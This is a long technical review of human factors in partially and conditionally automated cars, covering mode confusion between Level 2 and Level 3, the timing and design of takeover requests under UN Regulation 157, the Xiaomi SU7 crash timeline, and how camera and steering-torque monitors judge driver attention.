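| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

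The number of drivers who tried to start Level 3 at the wrong time is four in the paper's text but 15 in its table. Four is more plausible, because a later analysis of the same drives found that five people made all the errors of that general kind.

The drivers who switched off Level 2 had pressed the brake or the accelerator. They eventually noticed the change on the display but did not understand what had caused it, so they switched Level 2 off again. After a takeover request, the car always returned to manual driving. Three drivers lost track of who was in control after a request, and two of them had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected to return to it. All three did so at their first request, which suggests that people quickly learn that the car returns to manual driving, though a buyer's first request will come in real traffic.

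With 16 drivers, the study can show that these errors happen but not how common they are. The researchers sat in the car throughout. For safety, they had told participants to leave Level 3 only by holding down two buttons, so the study does not show what people believe after braking or steering in Level 3, where the Delft survey found so much disagreement.

### Preconceptions and displays

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, studied the same 16 drivers on the same drives to find out why the errors happened. They matched video of each error with what the driver said at the time and in an interview afterwards, then assigned each error to one main source. They attributed 28 of the 64 errors to misunderstanding what each system was for, 13 to habits from other cars, 12 to expectations from sources such as the media, and 11 to too much trust in what the system could handle.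 One driver had just heard that Level 3 was for highways only, but still wanted to use it in the city because he or she had read that it worked well there. Others kept supervising in Level 3 because they believed the law held them responsible whatever the car was doing.

One of the two displays was an older design that had misled drivers in an earlier study. The researchers had designed the other to show more clearly what the system could do and what the driver had to do. The errors add up to 31 with the older design and 33 with the new one. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that the drivers' preconceptions mattered more than the display.

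The evidence supports only the conclusion that this particular redesign did not solve the problem. The two displays had similar error totals, but the counts for some types of error differed more. Drivers tried to start Level 3 at the wrong moment 16 times with the older display and 3 times with the new one. They took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 4 times with the older display, which had a large picture of a hand on the wheel, and 7 times with the new one, which had only a small icon. A few people repeating the same mistake could have produced either difference. Neither display explained why the car had refused to start Level 3, so the study did not test whether an explanation would have stopped the repeated attempts. The researchers also used judgement to assign each error to a single source, and they acknowledge that the sources overlap.

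### Steering together with the car

Manufacturers have chosen opposite rules for what happens when a driver steers lightly in Level 2, so light steering is a good test of whether owners understand a manufacturer's intentions. With cooperative steering, lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Ford and Nissan had cooperative systems when Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners in 2023 and 2024, about 315 for each of four makes. In Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise, lane centering switched off when the driver steered, and GM's came back on only after the driver had re-centered the car.

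The owners watched a video of a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other, and said how their own system would respond. Most owners of each make thought the system would stay on, which is true of the Fords and Nissans but not of the Teslas and GMs. The answers were so similar across the four makes that even the correct ones may not reflect much knowledge of the car.

One argument for switching lane centering off when the driver steers is that, if it stays on, a driver who believes it is off may feel the wheel move unexpectedly. But a Tesla or GM owner who steers over to give a lorry more room may assume that lane centering is still on and relax when nothing is keeping the car in its lane.

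Mueller and colleagues also showed owners a video in which their car overtook a pickup whose trailer had been swerving. Owners of cooperative systems were 48% less likely than the others to say they would have no hands on the wheel, though the absolute difference was small, roughly 5% of owners against 10%. They were also 29% more likely to say they would steer towards one side of the lane. Owners were only saying what they would do, and people who like to stay involved may choose different cars. The researchers adjusted for how often owners drove hands-free and for how they would steer without the system, but could not rule out this effect.

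### What behaviour reveals about belief

Many studies infer mode confusion from what drivers do. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, argue that this is weak evidence because a confused driver can behave just like one who knowingly ignores the road. Their example is a driver who answers a text message while using Level 2. He may think that the car is in a mode that allows texting, or he may know that he should be watching the road and have decided that the message matters more.

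Correct behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of whether a driver knows which mode the car is in. A driver who is mistaken about the mode may still do the right thing by chance or because the car's design guides him towards it. One example is the pilot who handled the aborted take-off correctly by following a procedure.

The objection affects some of the Gothenburg results more than others. Drivers who kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 may have been confused, distrusted the car, or felt more comfortable that way. In two of the 11 cases where drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, their hands hovered next to it, which looks more like testing the system than mistaking it for another. The evidence of confusion is stronger for the drivers who said they did not know which mode they were in.

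Plum and Shi distinguish knowing what each mode does from knowing which mode is active. A driver can know one without the other, so a test needs to measure both. They know of no standard test, and recommend combining several measures so that one measure can rule out explanations that another leaves open.

Drivers' behaviour can be misleading evidence of what they understand. Suppose 100 drivers go from Level 3 to Level 2, and 12 take their hands off the wheel. When asked immediately, 3 of the 12 think they are still in Level 3, 4 know they are in Level 2 but think it is hands-free, and 5 know the rule and are ignoring it. Of the 88 who keep their hands on the wheel, 6 also think they are in Level 3. In total, 13 drivers are confused (3 + 4 + 6), but counting the drivers with their hands off the wheel would give 12, and only 7 of those are confused. The 5 who ignore the rule need a driver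 monitoring system more than a clearer display.

### Design choices

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes, as Sarter and Woods recommended for aircraft. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than when they had only Level 2. But removing a mode has drawbacks. Making firm steering switch off cruise control as well would remove the invented car's hidden fourth mode, but a driver who swerved around a pothole would then also lose speed control. All nine brands in the Delft comparison keep speed control on when the driver steers firmly.

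Where several modes remain, an action should have the same result in as many of them as possible. The Delft researchers propose that a car should always return to manual driving after a takeover request, whatever the previous mode. More than 90% of their respondents already expected to control speed, distance and steering at that point. The invented car also needs separate buttons for Level 2 and Level 3, because using one button for both is exactly the kind of design that Norman says causes errors.

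The owners' expectations support cooperative steering, as does, more weakly, their stated willingness to keep their hands on the wheel. The IIHS includes cooperative steering in its ratings. Its *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) says that lane centering should encourage drivers to share the steering, because a system that switches off whenever they adjust the wheel may discourage them from staying physically involved.

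Displays help most when they state what the driver must do. Kim and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which a permanent icon or text about keeping hands on the wheel improved understanding of that rule in Level 2. Adding a sound is not always enough, since drivers in Wilson's study missed an unintended switch-off despite one. Sarter and Woods suggested displays that also show how the automation reached its current mode and what it will do next. In a car, that could be a message such as "Lane centering off: you braked", which would have explained what puzzled the Gothenburg drivers.

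A car could also block an action until the driver has met the conditions for the new mode. This works for switching automation on, but it is dangerous for switching it off, because a driver who brakes or steers to avoid a collision must not have to meet any conditions first.

A system's name and advertising shape drivers' beliefs about it before their first drive. Novakazi and colleagues cite work by Singer and colleagues, who found that branding and training materials changed what drivers expected of a Level 2 system. Manufacturers can avoid names that suggest self-driving, but they cannot control what buyers read about other companies' cars.

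Several studies have found that trained drivers make fewer mode errors. In the survey by Mohammad and colleagues, owners who correctly and confidently identified their car's features were more likely to mention an explanation from the dealer, earlier use or clear feedback from the car. This is only an association, and a dealer's explanation does not reach someone who borrows the car or buys it second-hand. The Gothenburg drivers made their errors within an hour of a personal briefing. Sarter and Woods found that pilots could recite facts about the modes and still fail to use them under pressure, so training should include practice at the transitions.

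### Testing for mode confusion

An assessor can start with the manufacturer's complete table of transitions, including those the car makes by itself, and check it against the real car. Each transition that reasonable drivers might interpret differently becomes a test case. The participants should resemble buyers, including people used to other brands, and should receive only the explanation a buyer would normally get.

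Before the drive, the assessor asks what each mode does and what the driver must do in it. During the drive, soon after each test transition, the assessor asks who is steering, who is controlling speed, and who has to watch the road. Asking for the name of the mode is not enough, because a driver may know the name and still have the duties wrong. Questions can prompt people to check the display, so some participants should drive without being questioned. In a simulator, the assessor can pause the drive and blank the screen before asking.

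Cameras should record each driver's hands, gaze and pedal use throughout, and how long the driver takes to notice a change. Afterwards, the driver watches the video with the assessor and explains any mismatch between the driver's actions and what the mode required. To judge a new display or rule, the assessor needs a comparison group that uses the old one. If the same people try both, the assessor should vary the order.

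Small samples can reveal a problem but cannot show that it is rare. If none of 16 drivers misunderstands a transition, the true rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, because 0.83^16 is about 0.05. Showing that fewer than 1% of drivers misunderstand it takes about 300 drivers with no errors. Few assessors can test that many drivers for every row, so the largest samples should go to the transitions after which the car stops steering or watching the road. If a software update changes one of those rows, that row needs a new test.

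## Timing and designing the takeover request

A driver who knows which mode the car is in still needs time to take back control. Designers have to decide when the car should issue a takeover request, how it should present the request, and how long it should keep driving while waiting for the driver to take over.

### From the signal to a steady car

A takeover has several overlapping stages. In the earlier motorway example, the driver took over after 4 seconds. This invented timeline fills in the rest.

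| Time after the request | Stage | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Notice the signal | Hears the tone |
| 1.2 s | Drop the other task | Puts down her book |
| 1.6 s | Look | Raises her eyes to the road |
| 2.0 s | Get ready to act | Grips the wheel |
| 3.0 s | Understand, in part | Sees that the lane lines have gone |
| 3.5 s | Choose | Decides to follow the car ahead |
| 4.0 s | Act | Makes her first steering input |
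| 5.5 s | Understand the rest | Finds a lorry beside her in the mirror |
| 8.0 s | Steady the car | Holds a stable speed and position |

Drivers can take hold of the wheel before they understand why the car has asked them to. The movement is much the same in every takeover, and the alert tone is enough to trigger it. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready varied little between situations. They suggest that this step is largely a reflex. Understanding the scene takes longer when the scene is more complex.

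For this reason, the review ends the takeover time at the driver's first conscious input, not when the driver's hands reach the wheel. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. But a startled jerk of the wheel passes the same threshold. If the driver in the example had swerved towards the lorry after 2.2 seconds, her takeover time would have been almost half as long.

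*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which drivers with a high mental workload or little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. Nearly all used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers or set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

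To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, the researchers compared conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
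| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a display alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

What a driver is holding appears to matter more than what they are looking at. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request, especially when the arms had far to move.

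Drivers take over faster with practice, so many published average takeover times are too low for a new owner, whose first request may come months after the purchase. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in more than one condition, so many of their takeovers were not their first.

Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared drivers around 20 with drivers around 70. Older people react more slowly on average, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by becoming less absorbed in other activities. In an exception included in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing drivers over 80, who are missing from most of this research.

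For real cars, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. This is less than half the average in the meta-analysis, but the drivers and situations may have differed as much as the setting did.

### Why drivers with more time are slower and do better

Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking, between how fast a driver can respond and how fast the driver has reason to respond. Drivers act as soon as they can when an obstacle is seconds away, but with more time they first check the mirrors and adjust their seating position.

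A widely cited experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013) shows the benefit of a longer time budget. Drivers given 5 seconds took over after 2.10 seconds on average, with 2.9 seconds left, while those given 7 seconds took over after 2.89 seconds, with 4.1 seconds left. Radlmayr and Bengler also concluded, in an earlier review of eleven studies, that longer budgets lead to later but better takeovers.

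The effect does not appear in every experiment. Clark and Feng (2017) found almost the same average takeover time with time budgets of 4.5 and 7.5 seconds. But the overall pattern is strong enough for Zhang and colleagues to advise against treating a short average takeover time as a design target, which a team could achieve simply by issuing the request too late.

### How much time is enough

Experimenters often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz gives its Level 3 drivers 10. The Delft review lists eleven experiments that led to recommended time budgets, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because some researchers judged success by crashes or hard braking, while others asked drivers what felt comfortable. In a separate study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

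In eight of the eleven experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not whether 10 would be better still. The list is therefore stronger evidence about which budgets are too short than about which is best.

Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from each recommended budget to find what they call the takeover buffer, the time left after the driver's first conscious input. The mean buffer was 6.0 seconds, more than twice the mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One experiment, with a recommended budget of 15 seconds, had a buffer of almost 12 seconds. Without it, the mean would be about 5.3 seconds.

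The review also proposes that results first improve as the time budget grows, then level off and slowly get worse. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review sketches this curve but does not measure it. It attributes the decline mostly to inconvenience and lower comfort, while safety stays high, so a budget that is somewhat too long is a smaller mistake than one that is too short.

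### Adjusting the budget to the driver

If drivers differ so much, a car could in principle estimate how long each takeover will take and ask earlier when it expects a slow one. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) explored this with 57 drivers in a simulator. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h towards a crash that blocked its lane. Each driver took control nine times, across three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task, always with a time budget of 7 seconds.

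Every driver avoided the crash. Takeovers that left a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds went best, with drivers braking more gently, worrying less and feeling more satisfied. The researchers suggest this range may best balance safety and comfort.

The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion. Because the time budget never changed, a driver could have a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds only by taking over within 1 to 2 seconds. The experiment therefore compared quick takeovers with slow ones, and the quick ones may have gone better because the road was emptier or the driver more skilled. It also could not test buffers of 8 or 10 seconds.

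The researchers derived a rule from the drivers' stated preferences. The car predicts the driver's takeover time and sets the time budget by adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. Oddly, this can give a slower driver less time, since a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds and one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

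The rule matched the drivers' preferred time budgets better than a fixed budget of 7 seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. But the drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might also have matched better than 7. Nobody has yet driven with the rule in operation.

An adaptive budget also depends on a good prediction, and researchers are looking for signals that could help make one. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers in a simulator took back control when they encountered either an unexpected pedestrian or a crash on the road. Beforehand, they either had no other task, held a conversation or performed a memory task. The researchers recorded skin conductance, heart rate and blood oxygen at the front of the brain.

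The type of hazard had the largest effect. Drivers with no other task took about 15.1 seconds to complete the manoeuvre when the hazard was the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds when it was the crash. The conversation and the memory task had no detectable effect on this duration, but they changed some aspects of braking.

The body signals were hard to interpret. Drivers showed fewer bursts of skin conductance during the conversation and the memory task than with no task, although people often expect mental effort to increase arousal. They also rated the memory-task condition as less mentally demanding than the no-task condition. A car that treated low arousal as a sign that the driver was ready could therefore be wrong. The results also suggest that predictions need to include what is happening on the road.

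The Delft review reaches a similar view. It rates traffic conditions and the position of the driver's hands and feet as well-tested predictors, and physiological signals as promising but vulnerable to noise. It is inconsistent about gaze, which the text describes as ready for use but the accompanying comparison lists as still emerging.

### Working out a time budget

At 130 km/h, or about 36 metres per second, a car travels 253 metres in 7 seconds and 361 metres in 10. To guarantee the driver 10 seconds' notice at that speed, the car has to detect the problem 361 metres ahead or be able to handle it for those 10 seconds.

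As an invented example, suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times in which most values lie close together and a few are very long. If the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, the mean is 2.8 seconds, close to the average in the meta-analysis.

On a logarithmic scale, 7 seconds is ln(7/median)/0.5 = 2.06 standard deviations above the median, and about 2% of drivers take longer. Ten seconds is 2.77 standard deviations above the median, and about 0.3% take longer.

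A driver who first touches the brake 6.9 seconds into a 7-second budget has not necessarily taken over safely. If the driver needs 3 seconds after the first input to get round an obstacle, that input has to come within 4 seconds of the takeover request when the budget is 7 seconds, or within 7 seconds when it is 10.

| Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers with no input before the limit | Drivers with less than 3 s left after their first input |
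|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 253 m | 2% | 17% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 0.3% | 2% |

Three more seconds of notice cut the share of drivers in trouble from about one in six to one in fifty, although the average driver would have managed with either amount. Crashes mainly involve the drivers who are slowest to take over, so the average is a poor guide to whether a given amount of notice is safe.

The tail of the distribution is also very sensitive to the assumed spread of takeover times. If the median stays at 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the mean rises by less than 0.4 seconds, but the share of drivers who take longer than 10 seconds rises from 0.3% to 2.4%. In a fleet that issues a million requests a year, late takeovers would increase from about 2,800 to 24,000.

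A typical experiment could not detect this difference. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants. The chance that nobody in a group of 20 takes longer than 10 seconds is 95% with the narrower distribution and 62% with the wider one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of drivers take longer than 10 seconds, a team would need to test about 1,000 drivers, each taking over for the first time, and find none who did.

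Even 1,000 people in a simulator might not represent drivers on the road. Participants know that someone is watching them and that a takeover request is likely. In the Delft experiment, the request came within a minute of the automation starting. Few participants will be drunk or fast asleep, and some studies left out drivers who never responded, because those drivers had no takeover time to average. Zhang and colleagues state that their analysis cannot support a general rule about what time budget is safe.

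Slowing down also gains time. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared from the request onward, it takes 9.5 seconds instead of 7 to cover the same 253 metres, and it reaches the limit at 62 km/h instead of 130. Engineers have to weigh these benefits against the risk from traffic behind.

### The Xiaomi crash

A crash in China shows that even a quick response can achieve little when the warning comes late. AFP (2025) reported that three university students died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, which controls speed and changes lanes on motorways, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. Navigate on Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

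Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data, which Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) reproduces.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver-assistance feature comes on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | The car detects an obstacle, issues a warning and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right, and braking is at 38% |
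| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The impact in the Xiaomi crash came roughly 2 to 4 seconds after the warning. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives the interval as no more than 3 seconds and compares it with an average response time of 2.3 seconds, which it attributes to NHTSA. The driver responded in about 1 second, much faster than the average in the meta-analysis.

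At 116 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 104 metres and more than 6 seconds to stop. The SU7 lost only 19 km/h before it hit the barrier. Harder braking would have reduced the force of the crash. The timeline gives only the order of control inputs, so it does not show what the driver could see, what the driver understood, or why the driver did not brake harder.

The feature had also issued alerts earlier in the drive because the driver did not seem to be holding the wheel, according to Xiaomi's initial report, which Fortune (2025) summarised. A Level 2 driver should have been watching the road and may have seen the roadworks before the car reacted, but a driver relying on the warning had almost no time to respond.

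### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for a Level 3 takeover. It applies to automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation first came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

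The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which slows it to a standstill.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal, plus a sound, a vibration or both; shut off entertainment on its own displays; keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Make the request more urgent and include vibration, unless the car is stationary |
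| 10 s at the earliest | Begin the minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over; switch on the hazard lights; change the signal again |
| From then on | Slow to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless the driver takes over |

The car may slow down during the first 10 seconds, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road. If there is a severe failure, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, so the driver might not get the 10 seconds.

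The timing of the request depends on whether the problem is known in advance. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody takes over. At a steady 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 163 metres and about 9 seconds. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, or earlier if the car is to brake more gently.

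For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation does not guarantee 10 seconds of clear road then. The minimum forward sensor range for a car driving at 130 km/h is 150 metres, which the car covers in just over 4 seconds. Many drivers could not take over and avoid an obstacle in that time.

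The car itself therefore has to brake for the obstacle. The regulation bases its sensor ranges on braking at 5 metres per second squared, which stops a car from 130 km/h in 130 metres. At the Xiaomi's 116 km/h, the required sensor range would be about 122 metres. A car at that speed covers 122 metres in 3.8 seconds, about the most time the Xiaomi driver could have had, but it could stop in 104 metres on a dry road. The regulation requires a lower maximum speed when the road is slippery or the sensors' range is too short.

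The 10 seconds are thus the minimum time the car waits for the driver to take over. The driver can use all of that time only if the car can drive safely throughout it.

Holding the wheel does not prove that a driver is ready, so under the regulation, when the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road. Alternatively, the driver can override the system by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The attention check should prevent some handovers to drivers who grab the wheel while looking at a phone, but a driver may still look at the road without understanding it.

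Some of the rules address confusion about modes. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car issues a takeover request and keeps steering, which is what nearly half the people in the Delft survey expected. When the system switches off, it must not change to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed, but emergency braking stays on.

A 2025 supplement to UN Regulation 157 changed details such as where cars may change lanes, but the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) mentions no change to the takeover times. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems more generally, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Late amendments to the new UN regulation, number 185, affected the fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A manufacturer whose system does more than keep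 to a motorway lane should therefore not assume that the sequence in Regulation 157 is sufficient.

### Sound, display and vibration

A takeover request needs to reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. A display alone is a poor choice because a driver watching a film may not see it. Sound works whichever way the driver is facing, and vibration in the seat or wheel can reach a driver whose eyes and ears are both busy.

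Adding signals to a takeover request soon stops making drivers respond faster. The Delft review includes an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019) in which drivers who had been watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a display alone, 1.97 seconds to a display and sound, and 1.95 seconds to a display, sound and vibration. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers would gain more from preparing and training drivers than from inventing new kinds of request.

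It is still worth using several signals as a backup, since a driver may be deaf or wearing headphones. The display can also show the driver what to do. Regulation 157 requires a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and the picture must become more urgent when the minimum risk manoeuvre begins.

Signals that indicate where the hazard is, such as a sound from the left, did not reduce average takeover times in the meta-analysis. They may still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre, which takeover time does not measure.

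### Warning in two stages

A car that knows about a problem well in advance can first tell the driver to prepare and later ask them to take over. The first message gives the driver time to put things down and look around before acting. Liang and colleagues' 2025 paper cites an experiment in which drivers preferred a 7-second interval between the two messages. With a 9-second interval, they paid more attention to their non-driving activity.

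A two-stage takeover request needs a lot of distance. If a preparatory message comes 7 seconds before the request, and the request gives the driver 7 seconds to take over, the message comes 14 seconds before the system limit, which is 506 metres at 130 km/h. This suits an exit or mapped roadworks, but not an obstacle that the sensors first detect at 150 metres.

The driver also has to perceive the first message in time. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested peppermint scent as an early cue before a sound. When an experimenter received the instruction to release the scent 3 seconds before the sound played, drivers reported smelling it in 2 of 8 trials. When the instruction came at the same time as the sound, they reported smelling it in 8 of 13. Technical problems cut the study from 54 planned trials to 33, and the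 driving scenario changed along with the timing, so the study cannot show which timing works better. It does illustrate that a person may not notice a signal at the moment the system triggers it.

Another approach is to keep drivers informed throughout the trip, so they have less to learn when the takeover request comes. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) gave people vibration cues about the road while they played a game in a simulated automated car. They answered more questions about the traffic correctly and looked up less often than people without the cues, and their game scores did not seem to suffer. The experiment tested what people knew about the road, so it is uncertain whether the cues would also help them take over better.

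### Getting the phone out of the driver's hand

The car can remove some distractions itself. Under Regulation 157, films, games and other activities on the car's own displays must stop as soon as the car issues a takeover request. This frees the driver's attention and gives them a signal that is hard to miss.

The rule does not cover the driver's own phone or tablet, although handheld devices cause some of the longest delays. A car can blank a phone only if the phone is connected and its software allows it. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted or head-up display as a safer alternative.

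A manufacturer could therefore make the car's own screen the easiest place to watch a film or answer messages. People would still use their phones, so the time budget has to allow for a driver who is holding one. In the meta-analysis's model, a handheld device raises the average takeover time in an urgent situation from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, and the increase may be much larger for the slowest drivers.

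### Judging the takeover afterwards

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, so assessing what the driver does next requires other measures. The Delft review found 38 in use and no agreed standard. Common ones include the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and how well the car keeps its lane. Another is the minimum time to collision, the shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle if both had kept their speed and direction.

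These measures can disagree. In this invented example, two drivers approach the same blocked lane with the same budget.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 3.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Checks the mirror before acting | No | Yes |

Driver A takes over sooner and stays further from a collision, but brakes so hard that the car behind might hit them. Driver B responds later and gets closer to the obstacle, but checks for traffic and then changes lanes smoothly. A test that measured only takeover time and closeness to a collision would favour the design that led to Driver A's response.

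An assessor should therefore decide before the test which results count as failures. These could include colliding, leaving the lane, braking in a way that endangers the car behind, or changing lanes without checking the traffic. Drivers' ratings of risk and workload are also useful, because people who find takeovers frightening may stop using the system, but good ratings do not make up for a near miss.

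The test should include different kinds of hazards, since Azimi and colleagues found such a large difference between a pedestrian and a crashed vehicle. It should report each person's first takeover separately from later ones, and give the result of every takeover as well as the average. It should also count drivers who never respond as failures. If 2 of 50 drivers do nothing and the other 48 take over in 2.5 seconds on average, the most important finding is that 4% did not respond.

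## Checking that the driver can respond

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep, and nobody is supervising a Level 2 car while its driver is reading. A driver monitoring system estimates the driver's state before anything goes wrong. Its sensors record only physical signs, such as force on the steering wheel or the angle of the head, and its software has to infer from these whether the driver is attentive and able to drive.

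### Steering torque and cameras

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, distinguishes direct from indirect driver monitoring in its *Assessment Protocol SA Safe Driving*. Direct monitoring uses sensors that observe the driver, while indirect monitoring relies on other evidence, such as steering input.

One indirect method detects the driver's hands by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A relaxed hand may not produce enough force to register. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied Tesla drivers whose cars used this method. Of the warnings that ended at their mildest stage and where the driver's hands were visible on video, 52% came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Some cars instead have touch sensors in the wheel, which need no turning force. Neither method shows where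 the driver is looking.

A camera facing the driver can track the head, the eyes or both. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls a glance made mainly by turning the head an "owl" movement and one made mainly with the eyes a "lizard" movement. A system that tracks only the head will miss a downward glance at a screen if the driver's head still faces forward.

Euro NCAP expects manufacturers to show that the camera works for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, and in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux by day. Some sunglasses block the light the camera uses. If that stops the monitoring, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds.

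Even an accurate camera measures only the direction of a driver's gaze. The NTSB found that the monitor in the Ford Mustang Mach-E could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight.

### What a forward gaze leaves open

A driver can face the road while thinking about something else. Monitors cannot yet directly assess this "cognitive disengagement", as the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) acknowledges in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), its rules for Level 2 systems.

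An attentive driver may also fail to understand the situation, like the drivers on Volvo's test track who watched their car hit an obstacle. Even a driver who is watching and understands the situation may be too tired or drunk to respond well.

Fatigue at least has visible signs. Euro NCAP uses these definitions:

| Driver's state | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Drowsy | Above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or an equivalent measure |
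| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Asleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more |

People use the Karolinska scale, which runs from 1 to 9, to rate their own sleepiness. A car has to estimate the rating from other signs, and Euro NCAP allows it up to 10 minutes of driving at the start of each trip to learn what is normal for the driver. Cars can also earn points for detecting impairment by alcohol or drugs, but the protocol gives no comparable threshold for such impairment.

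### Two rules for the same glances

The monitor's software needs a rule for turning a stream of gaze estimates into warnings. Two cars with identical cameras can give the same driver very different warnings if their rules differ.

A resetting timer counts the seconds since the driver last looked forward. Any forward glance returns it to zero, and the car warns the driver if the count reaches a threshold. The 2022 Mach-E had such a timer, with a 5-second threshold. Before the fatal crash in San Antonio, the driver's brief glances at the road kept resetting it.

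The alternative is to add up the time the driver spends looking away. The car warns the driver when the total within a recent period reaches a limit, and resets the total only after the driver has looked ahead long enough to take in the scene.

Euro NCAP awards points for detecting both long glances and repeated short ones. A "long distraction" is a single look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds. A "short distraction" is a total of 10 seconds spent looking away from the road within 30 seconds, although manufacturers may propose another method. The NTSB, citing the October 2025 version of the protocol, reports that looking forward for 2 seconds resets the total. The July 2026 version instead requires a look long enough for the driver to "fully interpret the road situation", without giving a figure. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) tells laboratories to use the reset time the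 manufacturer declares.

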